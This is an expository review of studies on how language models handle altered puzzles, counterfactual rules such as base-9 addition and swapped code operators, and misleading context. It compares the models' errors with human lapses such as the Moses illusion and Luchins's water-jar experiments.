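In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the number of pairs each month is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 in the twelfth month. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the puzzle so that the first pair is permanently infertile. The number therefore stays at one pair.

A model without a thinking mode gave this answer. A model that wrote out its reasoning noted the condition but dismissed its literal meaning as trivial. It concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

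The model's answer took account of the word "infertile" but replaced what the prompt said with something that made the familiar puzzle work. "Permanently" is much harder to excuse as a slip than the wording about the ants, because it is there only to exclude "temporarily". This answer would pass a comprehension check and still count as recitation. It also involves inferring that nobody would ask such an easy question, which would be a sensible guess about many puzzles.

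The rabbits belong to PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions based on ten puzzle ideas. To separate overlooking a condition from overriding it, Jang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether the early part of each response took the altered condition into account. They then calculated accuracy among the responses that did:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\text{correct responses that took the condition into account}}{\text{all responses that took the condition into account}}$$

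For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, this figure was 74% with thinking off and 38% with thinking on. The table shows, in percent, ordinary accuracy and the share of responses that took the condition into account for the four models the researchers tested in both modes.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Took condition into account, off | Took condition into account, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
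| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

With thinking on, the two Qwen models took the condition into account more often but gave the right answer much less often. The first measure is rough because the judge only checked whether any of the first 15 paragraphs resembled a step of the reference solution, and longer responses have more chances to match. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on that judgment.

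Thinking doesn't always hurt. On RoR-Bench's altered problems, it made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (27% without thinking, 25% with) or Gemini 2.0 Flash (21% without, 24% with). In Phantom Recall, the thinking models did better. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 got wrong. But these are different models, so thinking may not be the reason.

Jang and colleagues also altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Qwen3-32B solved 30% of these with its normal thinking and 51% when the researchers cut the thinking off after 2,000 tokens. On the original problems, however, the same limit reduced its score from 73% to 29%, so a short limit isn't much of a remedy. More thinking slightly helped o4-mini on the altered problems, so length alone probably doesn't cause models to return to the familiar solution.

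### Riddles with the trick removed

None of these tests has scores for people on the same originals and variants. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave 30 matched pairs of riddles to nine models and 100 adults. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

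Each model answered all 60 items ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Each person answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the models' responses, and its grades closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 240. Two people graded the human responses.

Models answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Treating the riddle as a trick question accounted for 90.8% of models' errors on altered riddles, and taking it literally accounted for 57.6% of people's errors on real ones.

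In a study by Fascendini and colleagues, models looked for a trick in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. People adjusted more, from 63.3% to 11.6%. The study's conclusion that models respond to the form of a riddle and don't evaluate its content seems too strong, since changing a few words made a considerable difference to how the models answered.

Some of the altered riddles might also lead a reader to suspect a catch and look for a clever answer. For example, the expected answer to "I have branches, fruit, a trunk, and leaves. What am I?" is a tree. But people mostly took the same riddles literally, so the awkwardness of the questions can't explain why people and models differed.

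The main results use a looser scoring rule than the one the researchers had preregistered (committed to in advance). The preregistered rule accepted a single answer for each riddle, or a single criterion where many answers would fit. While grading, the researchers found that other answers also worked. For example, one riddle asks how three girls can share one umbrella and stay dry. The standard answer is that it isn't raining, but a big umbrella would also work. Under the preregistered rule, people scored 36.7% on real riddles and 77.4% on altered ones. The models' gap was also somewhat wider under that rule, so the looser rule didn't create the result.

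The looser rule makes accuracy a poor measure of context-following. For the altered cowboy riddle, the answer that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on Monday counts as correct because it is logically possible, so a model can recite the old trick and still be marked correct. The share of responses in which the model looks for a trick measures recitation better here than the share of wrong answers.

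### The memory check and the two odds ratios

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether each model had memorized each real riddle. They gave the model the first 40% of the riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word, a form of prefix extraction. They scored the result with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. They counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly verbatim. The table shows the percentage of riddles each model completed nearly verbatim and its percentage accuracy.

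| | Riddles completed nearly verbatim | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
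| People | – | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The three models that had memorized the fewest riddles did worst on the original riddles but beat every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro on the altered ones. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing their averages provides only weak evidence about the effect of memory.

The researchers therefore analyzed individual riddles, using a statistical model that allows for some models being more accurate than others and some riddles being easier than others. It expresses the effect of memory as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong:

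$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds ratio here is the number by which these odds are multiplied when the ROUGE-L score increases by one standard deviation, a typical difference in how well the models recalled the riddles. It was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84) on real riddles and 0.76 (0.64 to 0.90) on altered riddles.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a real riddle (odds of 4) and a 50% chance of solving the altered version (odds of 1). If it remembers the original riddle one standard deviation better, its odds on the real riddle rise to 4 × 1.43 = 5.72, a probability of about 85%. The same improvement in memory lowers its odds on the altered version to 0.76, or about 43%.

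This is the strongest evidence from these puzzle tests linking memorization to error, because the same memory score predicts success on one version and failure on the other. If the score only reflected how capable a model was, it should have predicted success on both. In the other tests, researchers mostly inferred memorization from a puzzle's fame or from the wrong answers themselves.

The effect is modest, however, and the study didn't control which riddles the models remembered. Widely quoted riddles may have the most recognizable style, which could lead a model to look for a trick even if it doesn't remember the riddle. The check measures recall of the question, and a model could remember the answer without the exact wording. The researchers didn't run the check on new riddles that the models couldn't have seen, though they chose the 40% cut-off so that the models couldn't score well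 just by supplying a stock ending like "How is that possible?".

A model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always recite its answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles nearly verbatim as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it answered 86% of the altered versions correctly, compared with 35% for Claude. The eight models other than Gemini averaged about 46% on the altered versions. Gemini also beat the human average on both the original and altered riddles, so the results don't fit a general conclusion that language models can't adapt to altered ones.

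Fascendini and colleagues report that no response used thinking mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. A model that thinks by default may have done so unseen, which might partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. The study also can't show whether thinking would have helped the other models or led them back to the trick, as it did with the rabbits.

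### Models of late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on these altered puzzles. The nearest evidence comes from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and people scored 83.7%. Tabbit, a third-party site, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

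These models have therefore passed the human average on questions designed to mislead them, though that average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Most SimpleBench questions have no famous original whose answer a model could recite, so a model might do well on them and still get an altered riddle wrong, for example by answering that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday. Even so, the scores of models from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

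### People make similar mistakes

People did well on the altered riddles in the Riddle Riddle study, but the researchers excluded any response from someone who already knew the riddle. They kept the models' responses to riddles the models had memorized, so the study compares models that often knew the original with people who didn't. People who do have a strong memory or habit make mistakes much more like the models'.

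The best-known case is the Moses illusion. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah and had been told to point out any mistake in a question. The experiment closely resembles a corrupted-context probe with a memory check and a warning. The illusion depends on the two names being similar in meaning, so hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon instead of Moses.

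The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied habitual methods in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). His participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off the first jar once and the third jar twice:

$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

After giving participants several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins asked them for 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3. Most used the old method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is much shorter. He then asked for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the old method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works. Many of the practiced participants failed to solve it, while people who hadn't done the earlier problems rarely had trouble. Some participants wrote "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which helped,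 but many still missed the short solution.

In the last jar problem, as in an altered puzzle, a familiar method fails and an easier one works. Luchins created the habit with a few minutes of practice, whereas a model acquires its habits in training, possibly from thousands of copies of a puzzle. He could also compare people with and without the habit, a comparison that most tests of models lack, so he knew that the practice had caused the failures.

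People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. One such argument is that all flowers need water and all roses need water, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that all dogs are flowers. *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in language models. These content effects require only general knowledge of what is true, not a memorized passage, so they are closer to a language prior than to the recitation of a riddle.

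### What the lapses imply

Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question has overlooked a word in the question, but few would conclude that this person can't reason. Luchins's participants also made mistakes under certain conditions, but their success under other conditions shows that they could subtract 3 from 28.

The same standard should apply to models, so researchers should check whether a model succeeds under other conditions before treating its failure on an altered riddle as evidence of inability. The puzzle tests include many such successes. o1 solved the boat problem when two words marked the change, GPT-4o recovered most of its lost performance when football fans replaced the chameleons in the puzzle, and Qwen3-32B did far better on PuzzleTrivial with thinking off. In those cases, the models had at least some of the ability they had failed to use. Inability is a more plausible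 explanation when a model fails under every condition, as DeepSeek-R1 nearly did with the unsolvable problems. Whether errors can ever establish that a system doesn't reason is a broader dispute.

The human comparison doesn't show that models reason either. Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, as the transcription models did when they replaced Greek words. A person who misses the error in the Moses question may be saving effort, and can usually see the mistake once someone points it out, while a model may be completing a familiar sequence of words. Human lapses also don't make the models' errors less serious for a user who needs an answer that takes the altered condition into account.

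A fairer comparison would test people who had also memorized the original riddles. Researchers could have participants learn the 30 real riddles by heart and return a week later for the altered ones. If participants then made errors based on the remembered answers, such as saying that a horse was called Sunday, the gap between people and models would be partly due to what each had memorized. If they still scored around 80%, difficulty in setting a remembered answer aside would distinguish models from people much more clearly.

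## Tests that change the rules of a familiar task

Researchers can also change a rule instead of a word and ask the model to apply the new rule. As with an altered riddle, the model has to work out an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. But a computer can generate thousands of problems from one changed rule, whereas someone has to write each altered riddle by hand.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic, which uses base 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right, so "10" means nine. The same sum then goes as follows:

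1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is one group of nine with nothing left over. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. Write the carried 1 in front. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this:

$$27_9 + 62_9 = (2 \times 9 + 7) + (6 \times 9 + 2) = 25 + 56 = 81 = 100_9$$

Addition in base 9 works the same way as in base 10, except that carrying starts at nine. A model that has learned to add in general should manage both. Given 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that only knows base-10 answers will write 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9. The correct answer is 100. Sums such as 21 + 34 can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because the answer is 55 in either base.

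### Eleven tasks from 2023

In the best-known study of this kind, Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, which gives the right output for an input $x$ under conditions $w$. Most examples of the task in web text assume the default conditions, such as base 10 for arithmetic. A counterfactual version keeps the task but changes the conditions. If a model has learned the task in general, the change should make little difference to its accuracy.

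Their 11 tasks include addition, running and writing programs, logic, drawing, guitar chords, chess and the card game SET. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and a version of Google's PaLM 2. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on three tasks when prompted to think step by step. The last column shows its score on the comprehension check for the new rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
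|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |

The two possible answers to the chess items are equally common, so guessing scores 50%, and GPT-4 scored barely above that. Addition is more informative because guessing would almost never give the right sum, and reciting base-10 sums would fail whenever the answer differs between the two bases. GPT-4 got 386 of 1,000 base-9 sums right, so it was doing something other than recalling base-10 answers. But a fully general procedure for addition, applied reliably, would have worked about as well in base 9 as in base 10. GPT-4 may have had a procedure partly tied to base 10, or a general one that it applied unreliably.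 Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can coexist in one model.

They also see a sign of memorization in longer sums. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit numbers to 83.4% on four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They reason that extra digits should matter less to a model that has memorized the answers. But memorized answers can't fully explain the result, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and a model could hardly have memorized most of their sums. A well-practiced procedure for base 10 would produce the same pattern.

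### Familiar symbols with new values

Some tests change only a definition. In one item from the Inverse Scaling Prize's Redefine task, the model must redefine π as 462 and then choose "4" or "3" as the first digit of π. McKenzie and colleagues report that every series of models beat chance at its smallest size, but more than half were at or below chance at their largest. A model that guesses picks "3" half the time, so only a score clearly below 50% is good evidence that a model favors the usual value.

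*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar problem with code. A line of Python swaps the names of two built-in functions, `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text, so the correct way to display the length of `x` becomes `len(print(x))`. The models gave the usual code, `print(len(x))`, a higher probability than the correct code.

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to physical constants and units of measure. A prompt of this kind might say that a minute has 100 seconds and ask how many seconds are in three minutes. The correct answer would be 300, but a model relying on memory would answer 180. Larger models performed worse and showed more false confidence. Prompt style and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on memorized values.

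Because false confidence rises, a confident answer is no sign that the model has applied the new definition. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports a related problem in text labeling. Most of the mistakes that models made without a definition persisted after the models received the dataset's own definition, and high-confidence mistakes were especially hard to correct.

These results seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too. But the tasks require different abilities. A weak model can do well on Redefine because it has no strong tendency to use the usual value of π, but base-9 addition requires some skill at adding. The 2023 study also found exceptions. On a task about placing objects by compass direction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9% when the directions were rotated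 by 180 degrees, while PaLM 2's rose from 84% to 91%.

### Programs in which plus means minus

Redefining π changes only one fact. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of most operators in a programming language and gave models the complete rules. Programmers do this on a smaller scale when they redefine an operator for a new type of object. In Python, for instance, they can define objects for which 10 + 3 gives 7.

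The researchers used a small version of the language C and wrote its rules in formal notation. The rule for a plus sign that means subtraction looks roughly like this:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 - v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The line below the bar holds whenever the line above it does. So if $v_3$ is $v_1$ minus $v_2$, the written expression $v_1 + v_2$ has the value $v_3$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the current values of the program's variables.

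In one version of the test, familiar operators trade meanings: plus with minus, times with divide, "greater than" with "less than". In another, the operators keep their ordinary functions, but unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replace them. The following invented program shows the difference:

```
x = 7; y = 2;
z = x + y;
if (z > 4) { z = z * 2; } else { z = z - 1; }
```

Under the usual rules, `z` becomes 9, which is greater than 4, so the program doubles it to 18. Under the swapped rules, `z` becomes 7 − 2 = 5. The condition is now 5 < 4, which is false, so the program runs the last instruction. The minus sign there means addition, so `z` ends as 6. With the new symbols, the answer is 18 again.

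The study covers 11 models. The table shows how often (%) some of them correctly predicted the final values for short programs that people had adapted from coding exercises. The researchers wrote each set of rules in two notations, K and small-step. Small-step breaks a calculation into finer steps.

| Model | Usual rules (K / small-step) | New symbols (K / small-step) | Swapped meanings (K / small-step) |
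|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 / 25 | 12 / 12 | 4 / 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to work step by step | 75 / 77 | 56 / 48 | 3 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 72 / 77 | 21 / 3 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 82 / 86 | 71 / 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 84 / 95 | 41 / 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 79 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 97 / 98 |

Most models did much worse with the swapped meanings than with the new symbols. They could apparently read the rules, since most were close to perfect on a preliminary five-option test of matching rules to plain-English descriptions, even when the meanings were swapped.

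When the meanings of symbols such as the plus sign were swapped, QwQ got 71% right with the rules in K notation and 7% with them in small-step notation. It could often set aside a symbol's usual meaning, but its success depended heavily on how the rules were written.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clear exception to the claim in the paper's title, at least on short programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy fell from 69% in both notations under the usual rules to 49% and 47% with new symbols, and to 26% and 39% with swapped meanings. Longer programs give a model more chances both to slip back into the usual meanings and to make ordinary mistakes.

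Another task required the model to list every rule it applied and every intermediate value. Only four models got any list completely right, and the best score was 35%. Gemini did no worse on this task when the meanings were swapped, so conflict with its stored knowledge wasn't what limited it. Scores this low don't show at what point models start to fail. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) therefore introduces an easier test, in which the model only has to predict whether a program will finish or stop with an error and, if there is an error, which rule the program broke.

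### Does thinking help?

Writing out steps has mixed effects on these tasks. It raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. In the table above, it raised Llama 3.3's score from 12% to 56% on programs with new symbols in K notation but did not help on programs with swapped meanings. Llama carried out long calculations better when it wrote them down, but it still used the wrong operators when their meanings were swapped.

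For models with a thinking mode, the style of reasoning can affect performance. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger ones. Given arithmetic in an unusual base, these models mostly reasoned straight through without checking their work. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Okay" made them go back and check it, which improved performance by up to 60%.

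One of their examples is 66 + 50 in base 7, which is 146. By default, the model correctly calculated the last digit as 6 and the next as 4 with 1 to carry, but then answered 116, the base-10 sum. When its reasoning started with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back, then repeated the addition directly in base 7. It got 146 both ways.

More thinking can, however, lead a model to a wrong answer. When asked for the capital of Greece, another of these models answered "Athens" after a short thought but "Thessaloniki" after a long one that began with "Okay". Jang and colleagues' problem about infertile rabbits showed the same danger in a task with a changed condition. Checking helps when the model has a reliable way to check, as it does with addition.

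Even a very low score can hide an ability that the model uses only occasionally. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of many arithmetic problems. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest DeepSeek model solved 8% of the problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If it had been able to do only a few of the problems, more attempts would hardly have helped. Its results are closer to what a model would get with about an 8% chance on every problem, since

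$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

Multiplication in base 7 was much harder. On average, the models failed to solve 40% of those problems in 32 attempts, while they eventually solved every base-10 addition problem.

GPT-4's results from 2023 are out of date. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number problem in its experiment, whatever the base. Those problems differ from the 2023 sums, so the result doesn't directly measure progress. The newest results on the redefinition and program tests come from models released in 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores on them for the leading models of late 2026.

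### Harder, rarer or in conflict with memory

A model may score lower under a changed rule because the new rule is harder to apply or because the model has had less practice with it, even if it isn't reciting memorized answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10. Someone naming a note of a melody in an unfamiliar key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

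Extra steps can lower accuracy even if memory doesn't interfere. Suppose a model adds two base-9 numbers by converting both to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. If each of the four steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the final answer is right only about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$). For accuracy to fall to GPT-4's 38.6%, each step would have to fail about one time in five. That rate is high for such small steps, but possible for GPT-4's conversions.

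Practice clearly affects accuracy. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and only 38.6% in base 9, even though base 16 needs six extra digits and base 9 needs none. Programmers use base 16 all the time but almost never use base 9. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was recalling memorized sums in base 16, because practice can teach a procedure as well as a set of answers. One worked example in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised it in base 9 to 88.4%, so much of the original gap did not reflect a lasting inability.

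A better approach is to keep the rule the same and vary only how familiar the answer is. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model decoded a cipher by moving every letter back one place in the alphabet. It was more accurate when the answer was a common word, although a rare word of the same length takes the same steps. In one case it decoded "jogjefm" letter by letter into i, n, f, i, d, e, l, then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel".

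The pattern was even stronger when the model counted a row of identical letters. It did well on multiples of ten but got most other numbers wrong every time, even though counting 41 letters is hardly more difficult than counting 40. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt greatly improved accuracy on some of these tasks. The errors come from a language prior, not from memorized text or a default rule, but they show that familiarity can mislead a model even when the difficulty stays the same.

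The program study controls for rarity in a different way. Plus and minus signs with changed meanings usually caused more errors than new symbols from a script that hardly anyone uses. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the new symbols should have caused more. The programs with new symbols were also longer in tokens, which if anything made them harder to process. This is good evidence that conflict with a learned meaning itself causes errors.

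The comparison isn't perfect, though. A program with new symbols still does what its author intended, and the short programs come from widely used coding exercises, so a model could translate the symbols back and recognize a sensible calculation. But a program with swapped operators computes something nobody would have written on purpose, so part of the extra difficulty may come from the calculation being odd. Researchers could test this by rewriting the swapped programs to compute the original results, for example by replacing every plus sign with a minus sign that now means addition.

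### Checking wrong answers against the default

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, but they can have different causes. On 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that answers 89 has probably added in base 10. A model that answers 80 has probably used base 9 and forgotten to add the carried 1 in the second column. The first error points to the default rule and the second to a slip under the new one. A researcher can count how often errors match the default answer:

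$$\text{default-match rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that equal the default answer}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 base-9 sums right. If 45 of the first model's 60 errors are the base-10 sum, its rate is 0.75, and its errors probably come mostly from applying the usual rule. If only 3 of the second model's 60 errors are the base-10 sum, its rate is 0.05, and trouble with the calculation is a better explanation. Redefine can't distinguish these two causes of error, because the only wrong answer it offers is always the default.

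A default answer, the one that is correct under the familiar rule, is good evidence that a model ignored the new rule only if ordinary slips rarely produce that answer. In base 9, 25 + 17 is 43, and in base 10 it is 42. A model that worked in base 9 but came out one too low would answer 42 and appear to have ignored the new rule. Sums like 27 + 62 are better because the two answers differ in every digit. A researcher can also give the model equally long sums in base 10 to see how often it makes each kind of slip.

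A single match may be a coincidence even when the base-7 and base-10 answers are far apart. The model that answered 116 for 66 + 50 in base 7 may have recalled the base-10 sum, or it may have calculated correctly and then put the digits together wrongly. A hundred such matches would be hard to explain as coincidence, but the comprehension check would still be needed to show whether the model had failed to interpret the new base or had interpreted it correctly and then reverted to base 10.

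The rate can also miss the influence of the default rule. Suppose a model runs the program above with the swapped meanings of plus and times but the usual meaning of "greater than". It computes 7 − 2 = 5, decides that 5 is greater than 4, and divides 5 by 2, which gives 2 because the language works in whole numbers. The answer is neither the correct 6 nor the default 18, even though the mistake came from using the usual meaning of one symbol. To find errors like this, a researcher has to compare each intermediate value with what each set of rules would give.

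## Tests in which the supplied text is wrong and should be rejected

Some tests present false information as true, and a model does well by rejecting it. The tests with base-9 sums and swapped operators instead reward applying the rule in the prompt. A model that follows the prompt will therefore score badly on the first kind and well on the second, even though it may be doing the same thing in both.

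*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) scored the same questions both ways. One question asks why magnets usually stick to a refrigerator door. Option A says the door is smooth, and option B, the right answer, says it contains iron. The table shows how two additions to the prompt change the scoring.

| Text added to the question | Model answers A | Model answers B |
|---|---|---|
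| A hint that the correct answer is A | Failure | Success |
| An instruction to give a wrong answer | Success | Failure |

A model that answers A has followed the added text in both cases. The hint is bad evidence about magnets, whereas the instruction changes what the user is asking for.

It isn't always so clear what the user wants. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 questions that each come with a false theory and usually several worked examples. In one, the user has invented a law of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity, divided by time. After three examples, the user asks for the "actual average net force" on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The invented law and the real one give different answers:

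$$\frac{4 \times 18}{3} = 24 \text{ N} \qquad\qquad \frac{4 \times (18 - 12)}{3} = 8 \text{ N}$$

FakeContext-Bench counts 8 as success and 24 as failure. In a test that redefines physical constants, an answer like 24 would be correct. The safety test suite *aiXamine* (2025) includes FaithEval, a benchmark that rewards models for sticking to a document even when it contradicts common sense. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often fail FaithEval by reverting to common sense, which FakeContext-Bench would count as success.

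The word "actual" is meant to show that the user wants real physics, but the user also calls the invented force the object's "actual average net force", so some models that answered 24 may have interpreted the question as a request to apply the theory.

### Misleading hints and model size

Samsami and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four open-weight families on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

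| Model | No added text | False hint | True hint | Told to answer wrongly | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 14 | 100 | 43 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 58 | 99 | 18 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42 | 2 | 100 | 32 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 18 | 99 | 40 | 29 |
| Phi-3 mini | 70 | 28 | 99 | 23 | 40 |
| Phi-3 medium | 76 | 41 | 98 | 12 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 25 | 99 | 16 | 37 |
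| Mixtral 8x22B | 68 | 35 | 99 | 16 | 40 |

They compared models by the share of its original accuracy that each one lost:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy with the false hint}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

With the false hint, Llama 8B lost 79% of its accuracy on MMLU, compared with 29% for Llama 70B. In all four model families, the larger model lost less on average across the benchmarks but more on LogiQA 2, a test of logical reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, no model scored above 4% with a false hint. None had scored above 42% without one, so they may have followed the hint because they had little other basis for choosing an answer.

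True hints raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 82% to 99%, so it evidently used them on most questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Its resistance to false hints therefore can't be explained by ignoring hints altogether. In another control, the models were told to answer wrongly, so low accuracy showed that they had followed the instruction. Llama 70B complied much more often than Llama 8B, but the larger Gemma model complied less often than the smaller one.

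The last control tested for memorization of the benchmark, because most models beat chance even without the question. Samsami and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 8B on the test questions and compared it with a model that had never seen them. As they deleted more of each question, both models lost accuracy in a similar way and stayed above chance. The researchers conclude that the larger models' resistance to false hints probably doesn't come from memorization.

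This experiment is too indirect to support that conclusion. It shows that a model can guess from the answer options without having memorized the test, but the researchers don't report giving false hints to the copy that had memorized it. A model that has memorized the answer B can reject a false hint of A by reciting B, so recitation produces the right answer here, whereas it counts as failure in most corrupted-context probes.

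### What later tests found

The finding that larger models resist false text better has held up only in part. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, wrote four versions of 1,000 questions: one with no added context, and one each with misleading, correct and irrelevant context. The misleading text might be a forum reply or a note from an answer key. Their main measure counts only questions the model can answer unaided:

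$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{right without context and wrong with misleading context}}{\text{right without context}}$$

When the supplied text was wrong, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abandoned 50% of the answers it could produce on its own. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this rate fell to 20% at 7 billion parameters but was 23% at 14 billion. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the models tested, at 10.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was at 12.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 was at 24.6%, worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.2%.

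Sun and colleagues argue that a test should measure "selective trust" instead of resistance alone. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B only on examples with misleading context, its accuracy rose from 54% to 63% with misleading context but fell from 79% to 56% with correct context. A test with only misleading prompts would have shown only the improvement. Training on all four versions gave the same 63% with misleading context and raised accuracy with correct context to 80%.

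On FakeContext-Bench, larger models were no better at rejecting a false theory. Li and colleagues counted the answers that matched either the real answer or the one implied by the false theory, and measured what share of these were real. This share fell slightly, from 27.6% for the smallest Qwen3 base model to 24.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one, while the same models improved from 45% to 72% on an ordinary test of learning from examples in the prompt. Among six newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55% and the others scored between 14% and 45%.

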